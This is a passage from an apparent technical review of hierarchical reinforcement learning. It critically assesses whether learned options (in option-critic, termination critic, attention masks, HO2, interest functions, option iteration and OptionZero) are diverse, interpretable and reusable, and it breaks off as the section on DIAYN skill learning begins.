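In another test, the Hopper robot had to cross a slippery block, which was moved by half a metre after a million steps. This is a better comparison because Termination-DEOC and option-critic had similar returns before the change. Afterwards, Termination-DEOC stabilised better and reached a higher return.

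In the last test, the agent moved up the corridor of a T-shaped maze and turned towards one of two goals. After about 200,000 steps, Kamat and Precup removed the goal that the agent visited most. Option-critic recovered much faster at first, but Termination-DEOC later overtook it.

All the agents kept training their options after these changes, so the results show that the whole agent adapted, but not that any particular option was reusable. The same limitation applies to the moved-goal experiment in the original option-critic study.

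### Can a person read the options?

The evidence for interpretability comes from example paths in the T-maze, OneRoom and Hopper. In the T-maze, both options stopped in the corridor before the junction, where the agent could still go to either goal. A single option then took the agent the rest of the way. Kamat and Precup take this to mean that the options follow different strategies, each focused on a specific goal.

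The stopping places fit this account only partly. Both goals lie in the same direction until the junction, so two options with different goals should differ most at the junction. Kamat and Precup mention it as another place where the options could have stopped. The options might still have moved up the corridor in slightly different ways, or the bonus may have been above average there because both options acted more randomly.

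Removing a goal also roughly tests whether each option led to a different goal. If each did, the agent could have recovered by choosing the other option, without learning a new route. Termination-DEOC recovered more slowly at first than option-critic, but its learning rate in this task was less than a third of option-critic's, so the delay neither supports separate roles nor rules them out. The stopping region hardly changed after the goal disappeared, so the termination pattern was stable, but this is little evidence of what the options did.

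The split between options is clearest in OneRoom, where the agent starts in a room and has to find a red box. On the example path, one option turned on the spot until the box came into view, and the other moved towards it. "Scan" and "approach" describe purposes as well as movements, so they are more informative than the "up" and "down" labels from Seaquest. Kamat and Precup note that the places where the agent uses each option may vary slightly between runs and during training. The split may not depend on the new termination objective, because the agent has only four actions, two for turning and two for moving, and the task consists of looking and then walking. Kamat and Precup also do not show what option-critic's two options did in the same room.

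In Hopper, the options ended while the robot was in the air, just before it descended. Kamat and Precup say that the agent uses both options there to keep its balance before landing. An observer might be able to predict when the agent will switch options, which is useful because landing badly ends the episode. But this explanation does not distinguish what each option does, so it gives no basis for labeling them separately, and it is unclear what the robot would lose without one of them.

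No one outside the project tried to label these options or predict their behaviour, and there is no interpretability score. The two mazes are weak evidence for rewarding diversity, because the reward bonus was off in both. Of the three examples, only Hopper used the bonus, and its options have the least distinct roles.

### Ending in a predictable place

The termination critic of Harutyunyan and colleagues gives options a different reason to stop. The intra-option policies still learn from the task reward, but the termination functions minimise

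H(X_f|o) = −Σ P(x_f|o) · log₂ P(x_f|o)

Here X_f is the state in which option o ends. If an option ends in one hallway 80 per cent of the time and in another 20 per cent, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. If it always ends in the same hallway, the entropy is 0. The calculation pools all the option's starting states, so an option scores badly if its end state is predictable from each start but differs between starts.

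To train the termination function, the agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end. Suppose an option ends in a hallway 60 per cent of the time overall and in a particular cell 5 per cent of the time. If it passes through the hallway on one run and ends in that cell, the main part of the update makes it more likely to stop in the hallway next time. The size of this part is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. Another part of the update corrects for where the run started.

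An option that always ends in the same state minimises the entropy, whichever state that is. In a small example with three states, termination concentrated on the state the agent visited most, provided that state's initial stopping probability was not too low. As with option-critic, options could therefore stop at hallways only because the agent visits them often.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the termination critic in a four-room maze, with an image of the maze as input. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The options had no access to its location, but the values used to choose between options took it into account. This encourages reusable options, because an option cannot change its behaviour for each goal. The termination critic learned better than option-critic with a deliberation cost across the settings they tried.

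In the maps Harutyunyan and colleagues published, the termination critic's options usually stopped in one or a few small regions. Option-critic's stopping probabilities tended to settle near 0 or 1 everywhere. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the termination critic's options as distinct, with characteristic behaviour, but the maps are examples, and they do not report how often this happened across runs.

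They also tested whether predictable endings help an agent plan. They built sets of four options with different destinations and degrees of precision, then computed state values for every possible goal. More predictable options generally made planning faster. The learned options performed about as well as the more precise options with random destinations, while option-critic's were only slightly better than primitive actions. Predictable endings could also help a person, because it is easier to plan with an option if one knows where it leads.

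But the objective scores each option separately, so four options that all end in the same hallway would get a perfect score. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw some diversity, which they attribute to training on several goals.

### Ending in a place that identifies the option

Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, instead maximise the mutual information between the option and its end state, given its start state:

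H(end | start) − H(end | start, option)

The first term is high if the agent can end up in many places from a given start. The second is low if knowing the option makes the end predictable. Equivalently, the objective measures how much a person who knows the start learns about the option from seeing where it ends. Methods that learn skills without any task reward often use a similar objective to train the policies, but here it trains the termination functions.

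The agent learns a classifier that takes a start state and a possible end state and predicts which option the agent followed. If the classifier gives the correct option probability 0.9 at a cell along the way, but only 0.5 at the cell where the option stopped, the option becomes more likely to stop in the earlier cell, with an update proportional to ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59. Choosing among a few options is easier than modelling every possible end state, as the termination critic must.

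Kanagawa and Kaneko used four options in a version of four rooms with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant one worth 2. Over ten trials, their agent performed best and found the distant goal in most of them. An agent without options always ended up at a nearby goal. Besides the termination rule, their method changes how the agent selects options and adds a term that makes the options' action probabilities differ. To test the termination rule separately, they trained an option-critic agent with these other changes but the original termination rule, and it found the distant goal only occasionally.

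The resulting options had clearly different stopping regions. For example, one stopped mainly in the two right-hand rooms and another mainly in the left-hand ones. Option-critic's stopping regions overlapped, and one of its options had no stopping region. But Kanagawa and Kaneko chose the best model from several trials for every map, so the maps show the method's best results rather than its typical ones. The new method's four options also differed less in their policies than in their stopping regions, since all four had learned to head for the best goal.

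In a continuous version of the task, the agent found the best goal in four of five trials. On one path it used mainly one option and switched to another near the goal. In a billiards task with moving goals, however, the agent with the original termination rule did just as well, so the improvement there probably came from the other changes. The new method performed significantly worse with eight options than with two, four or six.

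Kanagawa and Kaneko left the termination critic out of their comparisons because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own code. This failure weakens the evidence that the method works outside the original experiments, though it does not show that the published results were wrong. The omission also means no direct comparison of the two objectives is available.

To see how the two objectives differ, suppose the agent picks options A and B equally often, starts equally often in a left or right room, and can end in a north or south hallway. The table gives each quantity in bits. The termination critic minimises the first quantity, and Kanagawa and Kaneko's method maximises the second.

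| Where the options end | Entropy of each option's end state | Information about the option from start and end | Information about the option from the end alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always north, B always south | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A north from the left room and south from the right; B the reverse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both north or south at random | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A person could name the options in the first row by their destinations. The termination critic scores the second row just as highly, although its two options lead to the same place. Kanagawa and Kaneko's objective scores the third row as highly as the first, although each option's destination depends on where it starts. It would also give the chessboard pair the maximum score if each option stopped after one step, because the start and end cells together identify which option was running.

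Only the last column distinguishes the first row from the others. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest using this quantity to add diversity to their objective, but they kept the simpler version. Kanagawa and Kaneko also considered it, but chose their own objective because it is easier to optimise.

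## Giving each option its own view of the input

Most of the methods described so far give every option the same description of the state and then try to make the options act or stop differently. Another approach is to restrict what each option receives. For example, if an option in Seaquest never receives the submarine's oxygen level, a person knows without watching it play that it cannot react to that level.

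Abdulhai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Specific Representation Abstraction for Deep Option Learning*, argue that unrestricted input partly causes option collapse. They count how many policies an agent has to search. The four-rooms grid has 104 cells and 4 actions, which allow 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, and an agent that learns four options over the whole grid has to search that space four times. An option that only handles 26 cells has 4²⁶ possible policies. But the policy over options still has to choose among four options in each of 104 cells, which adds another 4¹⁰⁴ possibilities. They point out that the search only shrinks if the policy over options also gets a coarser view, such as the room instead of the cell.

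### A mask for each option

Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, let the agent learn the restriction. Each option o has a mask, h_o, with a number between 0 and 1 for every component of the observation s. The option receives

x_o = h_o(s) ⊙ s

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists component by component. The option's policy, termination function and value all depend on x_o instead of s. A mask value of 0 removes a component, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged.

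In four rooms, the observation has one entry per cell, which is 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the rest. The masks do not depend on the observation, so each one is a map with one number per cell. Suppose an option's mask is 1 in the upper-left room and 0 elsewhere. The option receives the agent's position inside that room but only zeros outside it, so it has the same action probabilities and the same value in every outside cell. The policy over options usually picks the option with the highest value, so outside the room it will tend to pick an option whose mask shows the agent's position there, and the first option's mask can therefore work like a start set.

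The agent trains each mask to raise its option's value plus a term L. In four rooms,

L = −4 · Σ_{i<j} cos(h_i, h_j) − 2 · Σ_{t,i} |h_i[c_{t+1}] − h_i[c_t]|

where h_i[c] is the mask value of option i for cell c, and c_t is the agent's cell at step t. The cosine similarity makes the options differ. It is 1 if two masks have the same proportions and 0 if they have no cell in common. The other sum keeps masks steady over time, because it penalises each step between cells with different mask values.

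For example, two options in a corridor of four cells might have masks (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9), with a cosine similarity of 0.22. An agent that walks the length of the corridor crosses one boundary, where both masks change by 0.8, for a total change of 1.6. If the masks were instead (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), their similarity would still be 0.22, but the total change would be 4.8. The steadiness term therefore penalises chessboard patterns, unlike the Hellinger regulariser.

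Neither term prevents one option from dominating. If one mask covered the whole grid and the other three covered a single cell each, no two masks would have a similarity above 0.1, and the steadiness penalty would apply at few steps. In a later version for Atari, Chunduru and Precup had to add a term to stop masks from shrinking to zero.

### Usage and masks in four rooms

Chunduru and Precup trained agents with four options, with a new random goal in each of ten runs. In their published example, option-critic used one option 88 per cent of the time, a second 12 per cent and the other two never. With masks, the shares were 38, 34, 20 and 8 per cent.

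The typical contrast is smaller than in the two published examples. Over the ten runs, the standard deviation of an option's usage share was about 0.18 with masks and 0.30 without. It would be 0 if all four options had equal shares, and 0.43 if each run used a single option picked at random. In the published examples, it is 0.12 with masks and 0.37 for option-critic, so usage is more even than usual in the masked example and less even than usual in the other. Chunduru and Precup also say that the masks reduce switching, but they give no switch rates or option lengths.

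After training, the largest territory (the cells where one option had the highest mask value) covered 48 per cent of cells on average, and the smallest covered 9 per cent. In 68 per cent of cells, one option clearly dominated, with a mask value at least 0.3 above the next highest, which was below 0.05. In most of the rest, two options competed. Chunduru and Precup chose the weights 4 and 2 partly by these measures, so the figures come from a favourable setting.

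They also report a probability of 0.17 that an option runs where its mask is below 0.01, and conclude that usage is largely consistent with the masks. If this is the share of all steps, the agent follows an option with an almost blank input on about one step in six. If it is the chance that a given option runs when its input is almost blank, it is not far below the 25 per cent expected from picking at random. Some of these steps may come from random exploration, but on either reading the masks are an imperfect guide to where the agent uses each option.

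Chunduru and Precup also fixed each option's mask by hand to cover exactly one room. These masks were the easiest to read, but the agent learned more slowly with them than with learned masks or plain option-critic. Two options per room helped, but the agent was still slower than with either alternative. Chunduru and Precup suggest that fixed masks leave the agent no choice of option, so every option has to be good. This fits Liu and Jing's finding that extra options help because one can work where another fails, since an option alone in its room has no backup. Learning was also slow in some runs with learned masks and eight options, which did not converge in time and were left out of the learning curve.

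### Moving the goal and blocking a hallway

To test reuse, Chunduru and Precup changed the task after 30,000 episodes by moving the goal or blocking a hallway. They froze the shared layers of the network and retrained only the masks and the output layers that produce the options' policies, terminations and values.

Agents with masks lost less performance at first and recovered faster after both changes. When a hallway was blocked, option-critic did not recover in several runs. The recovery results appear only as curves averaged over ten runs, with shading of a quarter of a standard deviation. This is narrower than one standard error, so the curves look more clearly separated than the data justify.

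In the published examples, the masks barely moved after the change and each option stayed in its own area, while option-critic's options changed almost completely. Chunduru and Precup suggest that an agent with masks had to reverse only one option's policy after the hallway closed, while option-critic might have had to relearn everything. That would be evidence of modularity, but they offer it as an explanation for the curves and did not measure it. They could have tested it by freezing three of the options and retraining only the one next to the blocked hallway.

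### Masks in Atari

In Atari, Chunduru and Precup used two options and applied the masks to 512 features that a network computes from the screen. These masks depend on the observation. One term rewards the sum of absolute differences between the two masks, and another penalises non-zero values. Each option ended up using about 20 per cent of the features, or roughly 100. Over five runs per game, scores were similar to option-critic's or slightly better.

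In Seaquest, the agent used one option about 70 per cent of the time and the other about 30 per cent. Chunduru and Precup say the more-used option seems to focus on fish and divers near the middle of the screen, and the other on the oxygen bar and objects entering at the edges. These descriptions are tentative because the features have no names. Each feature can also combine information from the whole screen, so an option with 100 features may still receive some information about everything in the game.

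They also tried masks on the pixels themselves in Asterix. One option specialised in situations where the player's character was in the upper half of the screen, and the other in the lower half. A person can look at these masks directly, but they took more tuning and did not improve the score.

### What a mask leaves out

If an option's mask is exactly 0 for some variables, its policy must act the same way in any two states that differ only in those variables. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* states this guarantee for hand-designed subtasks and the variables they ignore. Anyone can check it by changing a masked variable and seeing whether the action probabilities change.

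Small nonzero values give no such guarantee, because a network can amplify a weak input. Masks that depend on the observation are weaker still. If a mask lets a feature through only when an enemy is near, the option can detect the enemy from that feature, even if the mask hides everything else about the enemy. Abdulhai and colleagues fix each option's subset of components for a related reason. They argue that an option that could consider many different subsets would in effect have access to the whole state.

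Even a perfect mask doesn't show what an option does with its input. Two options could have the same mask over the upper-left room but lead to different hallways. In four rooms, the masks show only where an option can tell one cell from another, although Chunduru and Precup say that a person can reasonably understand the options' behaviour from them.

### Hiding the target from every option

*Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, by Wulfmeier and colleagues, presents a method called Hindsight Off-policy Options (HO2). In some of its experiments, the policy over options receives information about which target the agent has to reach and where the targets are, but none of the options do.

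HO2 treats the option as a latent variable during training. Instead of relying on a record of which option ran, it calculates the probability of each option at every step of a stored episode by summing over all possible previous options:

p_t(o) ∝ Σ_{o′} p_{t−1}(o′) · π_{o′}(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}) · P(o|s_t, o′)

P(o|s_t, o′) is the probability that o is running after o′, either because o′ continued or because it stopped and the policy over options picked o. Suppose options A and B start out equally likely, and A goes left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.3. If the agent goes left, the probability that A was running is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If each option then stops with probability 0.2 and a fair coin toss picks the next one, the same option is running at the next step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A is therefore running at the next step with probability 0.75 ×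 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70.

Every option can then learn from every step, even those where it didn't run. This may slow the feedback loop in which neglected options fall behind. In practice, however, Wulfmeier and colleagues dropped the factor for past actions because training on old data was more stable without it. In the example, A's probability would then stay at 0.5, because the agent's move to the left would no longer count as evidence.

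The calculation can also limit switching. The program counts the switches and sums only over sequences with, say, at most two switches in eight steps. Unlike a deliberation cost, this limit does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

To see how options divide behaviour, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a rolling ball and two four-legged robots, an "Ant" with two joints per leg and a "Quadruped" with three, to reach one of three targets. Each arrow in the table goes from the result for agents whose options received the target as input to the result for agents whose options did not, with both averaged over five runs. The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if an option's actions, or the states where it runs, are closer to one another than to those of the nearest other option.

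| Body | Switching limited | Entropy of option use | Switch rate | Silhouette, actions | Silhouette, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | No | 2.11 → 2.12 | 0.20 → 0.35 | −0.27 → −0.06 | −0.11 → −0.16 |
| Ant | No | 1.58 → 2.12 | 0.27 → 0.30 | −0.15 → −0.05 | −0.18 → −0.07 |
| Quadruped | No | 1.79 → 2.21 | 0.34 → 0.40 | −0.08 → 0.03 | −0.11 → −0.04 |
| Ball | Yes | 1.80 → 2.23 | 0.02 → 0.14 | −0.30 → −0.13 | −0.25 → −0.11 |
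| Ant | Yes | 1.60 → 2.22 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.12 → −0.05 | −0.15 → −0.05 |
| Quadruped | Yes | 1.55 → 2.23 | 0.19 → 0.17 | −0.07 → −0.03 | −0.13 → −0.03 |

Hiding the target from the options made the agents use them more evenly, although the ball's usage hardly changed when switching was unlimited. This is because an option that doesn't know the target cannot reliably reach it alone, so the policy over options has to steer by switching. Switching increased in five of the six comparisons. When the options knew the target, limiting switches made the ball and the Quadruped use their options less evenly, perhaps because one option could then handle most of the task.

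The evidence that the options formed separate clusters is much weaker. Hiding the target raised the silhouette scores in all but one of the comparisons in the table, but only one score was above zero, and only slightly. By this measure, the options still overlapped heavily. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show high separation and say that several options may represent the same behaviour. They are interested only in the relative scores.

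The researchers could describe the ball's options as turning left or right with different amounts of forward push. They suspect that the other bodies' options were short motor patterns, because those agents switched options more often than the ball did. That was true when the options' input included the target, but without it, the Ant switched slightly less often than the ball. A simpler explanation for why the ball's options were easier to describe is that the ball has only two action dimensions, which a person can plot and read, while the Ant has eight.

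HO2 also offers some evidence of reuse. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained options on easier robot-arm tasks, such as reaching for a block, and then trained a new policy over those options on the hardest task. Limiting how often the agent switched options clearly helped there, though it had made little difference when the agent learned everything from scratch. But the options kept training on the new task, so the experiment did not test whether they could be reused unchanged. In a separate experiment, they hid the task from the termination functions as well. Learning was slightly faster at first, but final performance was lower, apparently because the right time to stop an option depends on the task even if the option's policy does not.

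### Learning where to start an option

Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, leave the options' inputs alone and learn where each option is worth starting. They replace the start set with an interest function, I_o(s), which adjusts the policy over options μ:

μ_I(o|s) = I_o(s) · μ(o|s) / Σ_{o′} I_{o′}(s) · μ(o′|s)

If μ would by itself pick two options equally often in a state, and their interests there are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The agent learns the interest functions from the task reward. When an option stops in a state, the update shifts interest towards the options with higher values there. Nothing in this training requires the options to have different regions of interest. The restriction is also soft because every option can still start in every state, as *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*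 (2022) notes.

Khetarpal and colleagues trained agents with four options in the four-rooms environment over 70 runs. Agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic agents. In the published maps, each option had high interest in a different region and its terminations mostly matched a particular room, whereas option-critic's options terminated everywhere.

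However, μ was fixed in this experiment and picked all four options equally often. Option-critic could therefore only pick at random, while the interest functions let the other agent learn which option to choose. Option-critic's options could start anywhere, so each had to work everywhere and had little chance to specialise. The experiment shows that options can specialise by region when the agent learns to choose among them, but it doesn't show that interest functions do this better than an ordinary learned μ.

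When μ is learned too, the interest maps become harder to interpret, because behaviour depends only on the product of interest and μ. For two options, interests of 0.9 and 0.1 with an even μ give the same choice probabilities as equal interests with a μ of 90 and 10 per cent. By contrast, Klissarov and colleagues describe how an agent using skill chaining learns start functions from whether an option reaches its subgoal, so a value of 0.9 can be interpreted on its own.

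The transfer tests are fairer because both agents learned μ. In the T-maze test that Kamat and Precup also used, the agent with interest functions lost the least performance when its most-visited goal disappeared, and returned to its original level. In HalfCheetah, Khetarpal and colleagues first rewarded running forwards, then backwards. PPO, which has no options, did best before the change, but the agent with interest functions did best after it.

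They then looked at each HalfCheetah option separately. One still moved forwards and the other now moved backwards, while both of option-critic's options moved backwards. This is some of the better evidence that learned options can be modular, because the agent gained a new ability in one option and kept an old one in the other, and a person can name both. But the evidence comes from videos, with no count of how many runs ended this way.

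In the room with a red box, the options split into scanning and approaching, as Kamat and Precup's did. Two different methods produced the same split, which supports the idea that the split comes from the task.

### Better evidence than distance between actions?

Restricting inputs or regions gives somewhat better evidence of modularity than pushing action probabilities apart, because a restriction leads to a testable prediction about each option. For example, if an option's mask is 0 outside one room, retraining the option in that room should leave the agent's behaviour in the other rooms mostly intact. A Hellinger distance supports no such prediction because it only compares options with one another. Hiding the target also gives the agent a reason to use several options, whereas the Hellinger regulariser can be high even when some options are idle.

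But a mask or interest map can also look orderly when the agent has just divided one policy into pieces. Suppose an agent has learned the shortest path to the goal from every cell, and each of its four options contains the part of that policy for one room. Removing an option would disable the agent only in that room, so the options would pass a removal test. However, each option would be useful only for goals in the same direction as the original one. None of these studies removed an option or froze the options before changing the task, so their results don't show whether the options are reusable skills or pieces of a single policy.

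Confining an option to a region can make it harder to reuse. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that subtasks should need only local information, so that an option is useful in more than one setting. The masks in the four-rooms environment select particular cells of one grid, so an option that had learned to leave the upper-left room would receive only zeros in an identical room elsewhere, even though the same movements would take it to the door.

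## Options learned for planning: readable in one task and not in another

Most of the methods so far add a bonus, a penalty or a restriction to make options differ. In *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, Young and Sutton instead train options to imitate a planner. The options come to differ without any of these additions because several policies can predict the planner's choices better than one can. Young and Sutton found the options easy to read in one task and mostly unreadable in another.

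### Imitating a search

An agent with a model of its environment can find good actions by simulating them before it acts. This search takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to repeat it in every new state. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, which trains a neural network (the apprentice) to choose the actions that the search (the expert) recommends. The next search uses the network to guide its simulations, so it finds better actions for the network to imitate. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, also trains its network on the results of search.

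Young and Sutton's method, option iteration, trains a set of options instead of one policy. From each state, at least one option should match the search results for some number of steps ahead. *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Young (2024) that develops the same method, gives the example of a driver approaching a crossroads in an unfamiliar city. Working out which way to go may be hard, but the driver only needs to consider turning left, turning right and going straight on.

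The search tries every combination of a first action and an option. With 1,000 simulations, four actions and five options, each of the 20 combinations gets 50 simulations. In each simulation, the simulated agent takes the first action and then follows the option for a fixed number of steps. The real agent takes the first action of the best combination and then searches again from the next state.

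The options therefore run for several steps only in simulation, so someone watching the agent never sees one carried out. Each option also gets an equal share of the simulations by design, so usage shares don't show whether the options have different roles.

### A loss that needs only one good option

To train the options, the program takes K successive states, s₀ to s_{K−1}, from the agent's past experience. For each state it draws an action, a_k, from the probabilities that the search recommended there. It then minimises

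L = −ln Σₙ ρ(n|s₀) · Πₖ πₙ(aₖ|sₖ)

The product is the probability that option n would choose all K actions. The policy over options, ρ, weights the options using only the first state, because a planner has to pick an option before later states are known. The loss is low if at least one option with a substantial weight gives the whole sequence a high probability.

Suppose there are two equally weighted options. From the same starting state, the search recommends going left three times in half the episodes and right three times in the other half.

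| Options | Probability of the recommended sequence | Loss over three steps | Loss over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left half the time | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| One goes left 90% of the time, the other right 90% | 0.365 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Specialists predict the search much better than copies do over three steps, but no better over a single step. The specialisation therefore comes from requiring one option to match a whole sequence.

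Training also amplifies small differences between options, because the update changes each option in proportion to its share of the sum. Suppose one option goes left with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. After three lefts, the first accounts for 77 per cent of the sum and so receives most of the push towards left. The second likewise receives most of the push towards right after three rights. With 20 steps in the same direction, the better-matching option would account for more than 99.9 per cent.

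No term in the loss compares the options with each other. If the search always recommends the same actions from a state, making the options differ there does not lower the loss. The Hellinger regulariser would still favour a difference in that state. The loss also rules out the chessboard pair, the two options that go opposite ways on black and white cells. On a straight walk to the left, each picks the wrong direction in every other cell, so both products are zero.

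The loss still allows collapse, however. If ρ puts all its weight on one option, the loss reduces to that of a single policy. This solution is as good as any other when a single policy can predict the search perfectly.

### Four directions in Compass

The first task, Compass, takes place on a square grid. The agent starts in a random cell and can move up, down, left or right until it reaches an edge. One edge gives a reward of 1 and the other three give −1. The good edge changes at random between episodes. The agent can't see which one it is, but it can find out by simulating a walk to each edge.

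In the thesis version, the grid is 15 cells wide and each step carries a penalty of 1/15. The agent has four options and runs 50 simulations per decision. Each simulation can last 20 steps, which is enough to reach any edge. There are 16 combinations of action and option, so each combination gets only about three simulations.

That is enough if each option moves in a straight line. An agent that starts at the centre and picks each of the four directions with equal probability has a 1 in 16,384 chance of taking the direct seven-step route to a given edge. If it instead picks at random among four options that each keep to one direction, the chance is 1 in 4.

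Over five training runs, option iteration quickly learned to find the good edge. Expert iteration, which learns a single policy, did much worse. Its policy mostly headed for the nearest edge, which Young suggests was a way to avoid further step penalties. Simulations that follow this policy rarely show whether the good edge is further away.

The published maps show each option's most likely action in every cell after 100,000 training steps. Each option tends to head for a particular edge, so a person can label the four options "up", "down", "left" and "right". Unlike the up and down labels in Seaquest, these also describe where the option leads, so in most cells a person can use them to predict both the next move and the final edge.

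### A maze behind a controller room

Young and Sutton's other tasks use mazes with a new layout in every episode. The agent can see the whole maze. It can move into walls, but the penalty for doing so is larger than the total penalty for taking the longest possible route to the goal.

The first test used a 7-by-7 maze that the agent controls directly, with five options and five-step simulations. Option iteration learned clearly better than expert iteration, even though Young had chosen the learning settings to suit expert iteration.

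In this experiment's control, all five options learned to match every search result instead of specialising. They did only slightly better than the single policy, so most of the gain came from specialisation. The control is less informative about redundancy, because the options share all but the last layer of their network. Options trained on identical targets probably make many of the same mistakes, whereas Liu and Jing's redundant options helped by failing in different cells.

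In the harder version, the agent moves through a 5-by-5 maze by walking around a separate controller room, an 8-by-8 grid with a button in the middle of each edge. Each button selects a direction in the maze. Every eighth step, the maze agent moves in the selected direction and the selection resets, so the agent has to reach a button again or the maze agent stays put. Young compares this to a robot that has to physically move chess pieces to play.

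This task seems well suited to readable options, since "go to the top button" is a natural subtask. Option iteration again outperformed expert iteration by a large margin, but only after Young lowered, from 0.1 to 0.01, the setting that keeps the search's recommendations spread across several actions. He then tuned this setting separately for each method, and expert iteration did best at 0.1. His explanation is that a set of options can keep several behaviours available while each option learns from sharper recommendations.

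Young and Sutton mapped the five options' actions in every cell of the controller room, for five different states of the maze. One option tended to move up, but they could not find similarly simple descriptions for most of the behaviour and concluded that the options were not particularly interpretable.

To check whether the options were at least diverse, the researchers ran them from 1,000 random starting states and counted how often each option reached each button. The counts differed clearly between options. This is better evidence of diversity than a distance between action probabilities, because the buttons determine what happens in the maze.

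But the counts combine many starting positions and mazes. For example, one option might reach the top button from 70 per cent of starting states and the left button from the rest, while another does the reverse. The two options clearly differ, but to predict which button either one will reach from a particular state, a person also needs to know what determines the outcome.

### Why the same method gave different results

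Option iteration produced useful and diverse options in both tasks, so usefulness and diversity were not enough to make the options readable. The loss alone can't explain why the options in Compass were readable, because the same loss produced unreadable options in the other task.

The difference in environments is the most obvious explanation, but the controller task also used five options instead of four, a larger network and shorter simulations. Compass had one option for each edge, while the controller room had five options for four buttons, so a one-to-one division was impossible. Training four options in the controller room would test whether this mattered. The researchers also judged readability from their own reading of the maps, not from a prediction test with other people.

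Young argues that options help when the best actions in neighbouring states depend on one another. He expects this to be common, because an agent usually deals with the same nearby parts of the world for several steps. Compass is an extreme case, since the right direction is the same in every cell. Young's argument is about why options help with planning, but the explanations of readability that follow are inferences from the design of the tasks.

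One likely cause is that the options receive different inputs in the two tasks. In Compass, they receive the agent's position but not the good edge, so an option can't go left in one episode and right in another from the same cell. In the controller task, they receive everything, including the maze. An option can therefore head for the top button in one maze and the left button in another, so its number need not correspond to a fixed destination. In a related result, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that hiding the target from their options made the agents use the options more evenly. Hiding the maze from the options in the controller task, while still giving it to the search, would test this explanation.

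The options also have a reason to differ for longer in Compass. No amount of training can make the good edge visible, so a single policy can never predict the search there. In the mazes, the visible state determines the best move, and a large enough network could eventually learn it. Young says options can still help before the network has learned the best policy well. At that stage, they are in effect alternative guesses about what the search will recommend. The search benefits if one guess is right, but the same option need not be right for the same reason each time. Liu and Jing suggested judging diversity by how much it reduces shared failures, and this loss comes close to training for that directly. The controller task illustrates how options could do well by this standard without having roles a person can name.

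The fixed length of the training sequences may also make the options' roles less distinct. In Compass, 20 steps cover the whole journey to any edge. In the controller room, the sequences last eight steps, as long as the interval between moves in the maze, but they start at random points. About seven in eight therefore include the end of one interval and the start of the next. An option that matches the whole sequence may have to finish going to one button and then head for another, which is harder to name than a trip to a single button. Young proposes learning termination functions that would divide the agent's path wherever a different option starts to match the search better. If these divisions fell at the end of each interval, the options might become easier to read.

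### Planning with written-out sequences

A later planning method, *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of these problems by making every option an explicit list of actions. It extends MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. In each state, the network predicts the longest sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that the agent would choose with a joint probability above one half. If the agent would take each of the next four actions with probability 0.8, the first three have a joint probability of 0.51 and all four have 0.41, so the option contains three actions.

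Across 26 Atari games, the average score was 923 per cent of the human level without options, 1,054 per cent with options of up to three actions, and 1,026 per cent with options of up to six.

The options varied with the game, but on average about three quarters of them repeated a single action. In Freeway, where the player guides chickens across a busy road, the most common options moved a chicken steadily upwards, and others kept it waiting for cars to pass. In Crazy Climber, the options often alternated up and down to coordinate the climber's hands and feet. In Hero, fewer than 5 per cent of the options mixed different actions, but Huang and colleagues describe a passage where these mattered. In 24 actions, grouped into four options, the player landed, placed a bomb beside a wall, moved away from the blast and then advanced through the gap while firing.

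A person who sees one of these lists can predict every action in it exactly, which no one could do with the options in the controller room. But the list does not show what the actions are for, and the network generates a new list in each state, so there is no "option 3" whose role a person could learn during a game. In Hero, "blow up the wall" describes several options in succession, and an observer has to infer that purpose from what is on the screen.

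## Skills learned without a task reward, and how disentanglement is measured

The methods described so far learn options at least partly from a task reward, or from a planner that optimizes one. In other methods, the agent first learns a set of skills in an environment that gives no reward, then uses them to learn actual tasks. Each skill is a policy π(a|s, z) with its own code z, which the agent usually keeps for a fixed time.

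Without a task reward, the training objective has to define what makes a set of skills good. Most methods use the mutual information between skills and the states the agent visits, so that one can tell from the states which skill the agent is following. Kanagawa and Kaneko's termination rule relied on a similar objective.

### A classifier as the source of reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a standard method of this kind, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a code z from a fixed list, with equal probabilities p(z), and follows that skill until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, receives one state at a time and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is following skill z. At each step, the agent receives the reward

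r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

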